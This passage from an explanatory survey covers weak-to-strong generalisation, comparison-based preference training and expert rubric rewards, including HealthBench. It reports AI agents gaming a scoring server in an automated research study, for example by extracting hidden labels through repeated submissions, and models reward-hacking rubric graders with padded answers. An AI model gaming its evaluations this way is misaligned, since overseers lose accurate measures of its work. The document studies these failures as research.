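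Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a more specific kind of patterned mistake. Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. It then fails on the minority of photographs where the two don't match. Let η_ℓ be the share of such photographs in the supervisor's training data and η_u their share in the student's. If the two models represent backgrounds very differently, the student's extra error from this shortcut is proportional to

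$$(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

In the theory, the student always outperforms its supervisor when their shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the supervisor's share is 5%, raising the student's share from 15% to 50% makes the extra error about 20 times as large.

In the experiments, on four sets of images, giving the student a more balanced set of photographs reduced its gain over the supervisor when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data. This was surprising because balanced data is the usual remedy for this kind of shortcut. The more balanced set presumably contained more of the photographs that the supervisor labelled badly, so the student was trained on more wrong labels.

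Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that gives less weight to labels it strongly disagrees with. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, which is good evidence that a student can partly overcome a shortcut. But in their theory, the supervisor learns from labels that are right on average, and it relies on the background only because it has too few labels. A programmer who sincerely believes that joining strings is safe would keep giving the wrong label however many examples were available.

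### Copying human mistakes

The supervisors in these experiments were models, and students may copy human mistakes more easily, a problem Burns and colleagues call "imitation saliency". Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than their smaller students did, even though a larger model should be better at fitting any set of labels. A likely reason is that pretraining had not taught them the particular mistakes of a small language model. But pretraining does teach models the mistakes people make, as the work on popular misconceptions and outdated code shows.

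EleutherAI describes weak-to-strong generalisation in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's way of judging than for the truth, but the student's prior strongly favours the truth. To use invented numbers, if the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 and each label on which the two differ doubles the odds in favour of the supervisor's way, ten such labels will overturn the prior. For a common human mistake that appears throughout the pretraining text, the prior odds might be only 10 to 1, and four labels would be enough.

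Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by making the supervisor's mistakes trivial to copy. To each question, they added the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This probably exaggerates the danger, since a real student wouldn't find its supervisor's answer in the question, but a model that predicts people well could infer much of that information. Burns and colleagues suggested using children of about eight as supervisors to see whether human errors have different effects from those of small models.

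They also worried that their language results were too optimistic because the pretraining data probably included human-written answers to similar questions. To check, they had AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen people do the task well. The experiment doesn't address the problem of human misconceptions, since this student had read no human text.

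### A search run by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), a study in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

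Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. When the agents were not given separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the researchers. At least on this task, the size of the improvement counts against EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything a student knows.

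The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score. Those scores depended on the correct labels, so they gave the agents information that someone supervising a more capable model would lack. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to suit the test set.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them. *Trust Functions* (2026) recommends selective trust of this general kind, because students trained on weak labels still tend to fall short of those trained on correct ones. The agents' version, posterior label modelling, works as follows:

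1. It asks the untrained student which of two answers, A or B, is better, using several wordings and both orders. The average preference becomes a starting estimate, and the spread shows how stable that preference is.
2. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example. The clues are the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree. No correct labels are available, so it chooses the error rates that make the observed weak labels most likely.
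3. It combines the starting estimate with the weak label by Bayes' rule, then makes confident results sharper and uncertain ones softer.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and corrects the labels again. It repeats this step once.

For example, the student might start with a 70% probability that A is better, while the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is, the corrected probability of A is

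$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

The label therefore changes to A, the answer the student favoured. If the supervisor were more reliable on such cases, with rates of 90% and 10%, the probability of A would fall to about 21% and the label would stay B. But if the student had also favoured B at 70%, even the unreliable supervisor's label would have raised the probability of B to 78%, so the correction strengthens a misconception that both models share.

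The agents' methods transferred unevenly to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the human-tuned result for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. This method relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code. The researchers allowed some retuning for each task but no changes to the methods. These results are better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents had developed the methods on a different task.

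A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied posterior label modelling to Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which chat answers people found more helpful. The gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. They found that the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies the method as posterior label modelling, which had scored 0.78, well below the best score of 0.97. The trial therefore gives little indication of how the best-scoring method would do at production scale.

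The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right and told the student to choose it. In coding, agents worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be correct. Others ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

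Anthropic disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. Running the programs is cheating in a test of weak supervision, but elsewhere it is a legitimate way to check whether code works, and it doesn't depend on what the supervisor believes.

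## Learning from comparisons between outputs

People can often recognise better work than they can produce. Many readers who couldn't write a good short story can tell which of two is better, and a programmer who habitually builds database queries by joining strings may still choose a parameterised query when shown both. Training on comparisons uses this ability by having people judge the model's attempts at a task instead of demonstrating it themselves. The model can therefore exceed their own work, as long as they notice when it does.

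The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives the model each task several times and collects the different outputs.
2. People look at two outputs at a time and choose the better one.
3. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices.
4. The developer trains the original model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

Comparisons also remove the advantage that common practice has in imitation training. A rater shown one safe query and one unsafe one makes a single choice between them, and the fact that 70% of programmers write the unsafe kind doesn't affect that choice.

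### From choices to a new model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater chooses the first is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. So if raters choose safe queries over unsafe ones 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score the safe ones about one point higher.

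The last step looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where p₀ is the starting model, usually one that has already had some supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. The solution is

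$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β D_KL(p‖p*). Only the second part depends on p, and it is best when p equals p*.

If safe queries earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of a safe query by e², or about 7.4. A model that starts out writing the safe version 30% of the time would then write it 76% of the time. At β = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the safe share rises to 96%. The multiplier plays the same role as the ratio a/b for a filter, but a developer can raise it by lowering β. At β = 0.25, a practice that only 1% of programmers follow would reach 36%.

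*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which includes a proof of the formula, points out that every output the starting model can produce keeps some probability. The formula also implies that an output with zero probability at the start stays at zero, so raters can't select a practice the model never uses.

Simpler methods can use the same judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. With a perfect reward model, the best of four queries would be safe 76% of the time and the best of nine 96% of the time, the same rates as at the two values of β.

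### Summaries and answers that beat the demonstrators'

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the method well known with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. These summaries served as the demonstrations, and hired labellers supplied about 65,000 comparisons.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters, the rate was 43%. Both models ran at temperature zero, so the larger model fell short of the posters even with whatever benefit voting could give.

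Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. When length was adjusted for, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. The posters were presumably not trying very hard, and beating a typical poster is less demanding than transcendence. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what the same money would have achieved if spent on better demonstrations.

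When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was light, summaries got worse even as the reward model predicted that they were getting better. With enough optimisation, its scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. This is called overoptimisation, where training keeps raising the measured reward after real quality has stopped improving. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

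In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied comparisons to a harder task, answering Reddit users' questions with references. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, then used about 6,000 human demonstrations to train it to browse and about 16,000 comparisons between answers to train a reward model. For each question, the best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

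A model trained only by imitation should be preferred to the demonstrators about 50% of the time. Nakano and colleagues note that it might do slightly better because it is less noisy, which is the voting effect again. But raters 68% of the time preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-only model's, so selection by the reward model clearly mattered. The comparison with the demonstrators was also uneven, since each demonstrator wrote one answer and the model had 64 attempts.

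WebGPT gave true and informative answers to 54% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 21% for the best GPT-3 in the original test. Access to a search engine probably explains much of the improvement.

Later work found that models can also learn from raters' written comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model improved its summaries using only 100 comments. Evaluators preferred the results to human summaries 51% of the time, give or take five points, compared with 35% for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on comparisons across many kinds of task. A rater can state in a comment what is wrong with a summary, whereas a reward model trained on choices has to infer this from thousands of examples.

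### Going beyond the best demonstration

Comparisons between demonstrations can be useful too, even if all of the demonstrations are poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this on eight Atari games in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For most games, they recorded 12 attempts by a program at successive early stages of learning and ranked them from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each moment of play a reward, so that clips from better attempts have higher totals. The training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with each clip's total reward as the clip's score. The network's input is the screen with the game score hidden. A new agent then learns by trial and error to maximize this reward.

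The agent outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent averaged 221. The agent's scores are averages from the best of three training runs, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. An imitation method given the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

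This is transcendence that doesn't depend on cancelling out errors. Ranking the demonstrations shows which differences between them mattered, so the agent can push those differences further than any demonstrator had, rather than just imitate what the demonstrators did. The agent can also try new moves in the game and get a score for each, unlike a chess model asked for a higher rating than any in its data.

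The network's scores for play better than the demonstrations are still guesses that assume the trend continues. In Hero, the best demonstration scored over 13,000 points and the agent scored zero. In Pong, the network learned to reward long games with no clear winner, though the agent still did better than the demonstrations. The learned reward for Q\*bert also matched the real score poorly. Even so, the agent reached 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but this was partly luck, since it had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board.

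When crowd workers did the ranking, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The method seems to tolerate a fair amount of careless ranking. It would have more trouble with a mistake that every demonstrator makes to the same degree, because the rankings would contain no evidence that it is a mistake.

### How raters can restore the typical answer

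Comparisons don't reward an answer directly for being common, but raters may do so without realising it. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and work out its effect on training. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model, and take p₀ to be that model. If q(y) is an answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias, the reward that raters' choices teach is

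$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the best solution gives

$$p^*(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{(q(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y))/\beta} \;=\; p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power above 1. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature. Many ways of opening a story may be equally good, and the bias then favours the most clichéd one.

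In the database example, take α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, with safe queries still worth one point more in real quality. The exponent is then 2, and the safe share after training is 58%, compared with 76% without the bias towards familiar outputs. The bias reduces the safe query's one-point lead by 0.42. It is most harmful to good practices that are rare. If only 1% of programmers wrote safe queries, it would reduce the lead by 2.3 points, and raters would on balance prefer the unsafe version.

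To measure how much raters favour typical answers, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other datasets, including the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those four datasets contains GPT-4's judgements and another mixes human and model judgements, so not all of these results are evidence about people.

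These figures are good evidence that preferences and typicality are correlated, but weaker evidence of bias, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may be both more probable and more helpful. The correlation also does not always hold. Stiennon and colleagues found that when both summaries came from models trained on feedback, log-probability under their imitation-trained models predicted labellers' choices no better than chance.

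The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they were measured with the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of 0.0057. The exponent would then be about 1.06 at β = 0.1, and would reach 1.29 only if β were as low as 0.02. The effect is in the same direction but much smaller than in the headline figures.

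Preference training seems to make models more repetitive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. DPO nearly halved the variety, but more than two-thirds of the total loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when no rater chose between outputs.

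Typicality bias is probably one of several causes of mode collapse, and other researchers point to different ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to concentrate a model on a few outputs, and that the penalty only resists this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes it to how training on instructions affects sampling. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to increase or reduce variety, and some models are more varied than the people they imitate. Some clichés also come directly from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's tendency to write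 stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

As a remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, which suggests that preference training suppresses less common answers without erasing them. The probabilities may not be necessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without them worked about as well or slightly better. Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers in the preference data or give extra reward for novelty.

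### Reward models for prose

A model learns little from a comparison between two stale paragraphs. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, dealt with this by having trained writers edit 1,282 paragraphs written by language models. The writers cut clichés, needless explanation and the like. Each edit gives a pair in which the edited version should be better and can contain phrasing the model would seldom have produced itself. The writers also scored each paragraph before and after editing.

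The reward model trained on these pairs agreed with human judgements 74.3% of the time on a test drawn from five datasets, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o. On pairs with one human-written and one AI-written text, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time, so using it as the judge would have rewarded the style the experts disliked.

Much of the reward model's 74.3% score may come from recognising AI prose. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, scored 65% on the same test without being trained to judge quality. When people had written both passages, the reward model scored 67.3%, about the same as OpenAI's o1. It matched the general public's votes 51% of the time, no better than chance, which is consistent with the gap between expert and general readers in the study of authors' books.

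Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu then used the reward model to choose among 20 edited versions of a draft. Nine professional writers ranked the chosen version against the draft and a randomly picked edit. Its average rank was 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two versions' scores differed by less than half a point, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The experiment shows that the reward model can pick out better edits. It didn't test whether a language model could train against those scores for long without learning to exploit them.

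Readers' votes are a much larger source of comparisons. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. The models' choices matched readers' preferences 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. Scores like these depend heavily on the pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs matched for length, grammar and factual accuracy, so that the stories differed mainly in creativity and style. Standard reward models were right 52.7% of the time, while models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were right 81.8% of the time. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that its reward models could select better stories from 16 candidates but had more difficulty distinguishing between similar good AI stories.

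A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories at every size. But when the judges supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, the immediate judges produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and the story-writing model both had four billion parameters, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, another case of overoptimisation, while the model trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961.

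The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings came from a third, larger model that was trained on Reddit votes and matched them 79% of the time. A higher rating therefore means that the model predicts Reddit readers would like the prose more.

Raters can compare outputs without explaining their choices, which is especially useful for writing. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million real judgements, such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They trained one model on the texts and judgements and another on scores for criteria stated in words or code. In creative writing and peer review, among other fields, the stated criteria captured 61% to 85% of the preference that could be predicted. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, they captured at least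 85%. A reward model that learns from choices can pick up some of the remainder, including whatever is conventional in those choices.

### When raters share the mistake

Everything so far assumes that raters can tell which output is better. Suppose they share the habits of the 70% and find joined strings shorter and easier to read. If they prefer the unsafe query as strongly as the earlier raters preferred the safe one, training at β = 0.5 cuts the safe share from 30% to 5.5%, and training at β = 0.25 cuts it to less than 1%. Imitation would have left it at 30%. As with voting, adding more raters with the same habits doesn't help.

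Recognising good work is easier than producing it mainly when the difference is visible. Safe and unsafe queries give the same results in ordinary use, so a rater who tests them that way will see no difference. Nakano and colleagues required references partly because checking a claim without them often takes expertise. After an earlier project produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought poor, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers and monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers. These measures help raters apply a standard but don't correct mistakes in the standard itself.

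For code, a developer can build the pairs from examples already known to be secure or insecure. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) did this and applied the preference only to the tokens that affect security, much as SafeCoder does. The models then learned to write incoherent code, some of which wouldn't parse, because a security scanner may find nothing wrong with such code. Also training the models to imitate the rest of each secure program countered this.

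In medicine, the information needed to judge which output is better is often missing from the outputs. Two doctors comparing treatment plans can check the doses and look for drug interactions, but if both believe in a treatment that doesn't work, they can't discover that by reading the plans.

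## Grading against expert-written rubrics

Experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. Without one, doctors comparing two treatment plans have to rely on a standard they keep in their heads. Rubrics are mainly useful in fields such as medicine and writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. An expert who knows that a common practice is wrong can add a criterion that takes points away from every answer that follows that practice.

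Experts first write the criteria for a question and give each one a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. The model in training then writes several answers. A second model, the grader, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The weighted sum of those decisions is the reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If criterion i has weight w_i, and s_i is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

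$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

with negative totals counted as zero.

Take an otherwise healthy adult who has had a cough and a runny nose for three days. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but suppose that 70% of the doctors in the training data prescribe one anyway. An expert might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that the illness is probably viral | +4 |
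| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +4 |
| Suggests rest, fluids and pain relief | +2 |
| Recommends an antibiotic | −6 |

An answer that meets all four criteria scores (4 + 4 + 2 − 6)/10, or 0.4. The same answer without the antibiotic scores 1. As with comparisons, the reward doesn't depend on how common the prescription is. If the model initially omits the antibiotic 30% of the time, training with the same kind of penalty as before, at β = 0.25, raises that rate to about 83%.

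### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of its contents, 262 physicians in 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation.

The grader is GPT-4.1, so the scores depend on how well it applies the physicians' criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians. Macro-F1 averages the accuracy scores (F1) for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with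 each other, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a second physician, but not a very reliable judge of any single criterion.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided physicians scored lowest in tests with models from September 2024, and that physicians could improve those models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians. The comparison probably favours the models, because most criteria reward an answer for including something, and a model can easily write a long answer.

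In a 2025 OpenAI chart, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench, o3 scored 59.8% and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2%. On a subset of harder conversations, GPT-5 scored 46.2% and GPT-4o scored zero. Vellum, a software company, lists length-adjusted scores for newer models on a successor, HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6%. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original benchmark. Astra's score may be out of date, since the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI later corrected the model's HealthBench results because of a misconfigured test.

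### Rubrics as a training reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for medicine and science. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Few expert-written rubrics exist, so language models wrote most of the criteria, guided by reference answers.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man whose blood is severely acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the lower dose and 4 for explaining why. It can therefore reward a model for departing from a routine calculation when following it would be risky.

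Gunjal and colleagues also compared several ways of using expert knowledge. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Fine-tuning on expert answers produced 20.4%. Rewarding the grader's overall impression of each answer produced 23.9%, or 31.7% if the grader could see a reference answer. Physician-written rubrics produced 34.8%. Model-written rubrics did about as well (35.9%) when the model writing them had the reference answers, but only 32.0% when it didn't, so expert knowledge still helped. In all these rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score. This method did better overall than adding up the weights.

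### Gains on other kinds of test

A model trained on rubrics has an advantage on a test that also uses rubrics, because it was trained to score well under that kind of grading. Multiple-choice tests don't give it this advantage. The most common are MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, which uses graduate-level science questions.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubrics built by consensus. Two experts each rated 99.3% of the criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those generated by a single model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters using the usual weighted sum.

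| Study | Test graded by rubric | Multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, compared with rewarding an overall impression | HealthBench: up to 31% higher | GPQA-Diamond: up to 7% higher |
| *ConRub-Med*, compared with the starting model | HealthBench-Hard: +32.7 points | GPQA-Diamond: +17.4 points |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 4 billion parameters | HealthBench: 26.1 to 31.9 | MedQA: 65.2 to 62.6 |
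| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 8 billion parameters | HealthBench: 31.4 to 36.4 | MedQA: 69.0 to 68.9 |

The gain was larger on the rubric-graded test every time. *ConRub-Med* has the best evidence of a wider improvement because its gains extended to multiple-choice questions, where a longer or more complete answer earns nothing. Its model also beat a matched baseline trained with both reinforcement learning and DPO on all six medical tests. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the models' exam results stayed the same or got slightly worse.

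Fine-tuning is also a stronger competitor to rubric training than Gunjal and colleagues' 20.4% suggests. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned the smaller model on example answers released with its rubric dataset. The fine-tuned model scored 35.1 on HealthBench, higher than the model trained on the rubrics, although fine-tuning lowered its MedQA score to 59.5. The two studies used different example answers, which may explain the large gap between their fine-tuning results.

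Rubric training raised the smaller model's score from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing test. Fine-tuning on example responses produced similar scores, 63.9 and 35.5. Two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the rubric-trained model's writing to the original model's in at least 98% of pairs. But no human readers took part, and model judges may be unreliable here because GPT-4o disagreed almost completely with expert writers about human and AI prose. Any rubric may also miss some of what readers value, since stated criteria captured only part of the predictable preference in creative writing.

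### Points for mentioning things

In a weighted sum, easy points can offset a bad decision. Suppose the expert adds eight one-point criteria to the rubric for the cough, such as washing hands and avoiding smoke. An answer that meets every positive criterion but also prescribes the antibiotic scores (18 − 6)/18, or 0.67. A short answer that meets only the original three positive criteria and leaves out the antibiotic scores 10/18, or 0.56, so training would favour the answer with the unnecessary prescription.

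*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that models learn to exploit this during training. Besides the ordinary HealthBench score, it measured performance on physicians' consensus criteria, which cover whether an answer gets the main decision right and weren't used in training. The smaller model's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

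The researchers showed that the incentive existed before training by editing the original model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Adding a needless high-risk test changed it by just 0.3, because no criterion penalized it. A needless test is the same kind of mistake as a needless antibiotic, so a rubric like this would do little to correct overtreatment.

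One remedy is to group related criteria and award each group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the cough example, the explanation that the illness is viral and the absence of an antibiotic could form one group worth 10 points. The warning signs and home care could form a second, worth 6, and the eight extras a third, worth 8. The long answer with the antibiotic then scores 14/24, or 0.58, and the short answer without it scores 16/24, or 0.67.

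Grouping the criteria in this way, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care, brought the score to 36.8. Having the grader give one score for the whole rubric worked about as well (36.7), but making the answers 42% shorter barely helped. None of these changes restored the model's original score of 54.1, so how the points are added up can't be the whole problem.

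Omissions in the rubrics are probably also part of the problem. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. After they trained a model with a strong grader, judges using the medical rubrics preferred it to the original on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

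This is a serious problem for correcting common mistakes, because the cough example relies entirely on the penalty for the antibiotic. Gunjal and colleagues found that the HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without the penalty criteria in their rubrics. Their explanation is that useful penalties are hard for a language model to write, since it would have to anticipate the mistakes that matter. A doctor who knows the profession's bad habits may write better penalties, but finding out would require a test built around those habits.

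### Satisfying the grader instead of the criterion

Even a good criterion fails if the grader applies it inaccurately. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three frontier models check the criteria that each grader newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

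Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were only implied, or treated a related topic as the specific point required. For example, a careless grader might accept "antibiotics have side effects" as an explanation that the illness is viral.

The weak grader's errors also affected results on HealthBench, where the model's score peaked after 200 training steps and then lost a quarter of its gain while the training reward kept rising. A better grader reduces this kind of overoptimisation but costs more to run. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using outside judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were without the rubric. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the same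 time as the real quality did.

### When physicians disagree

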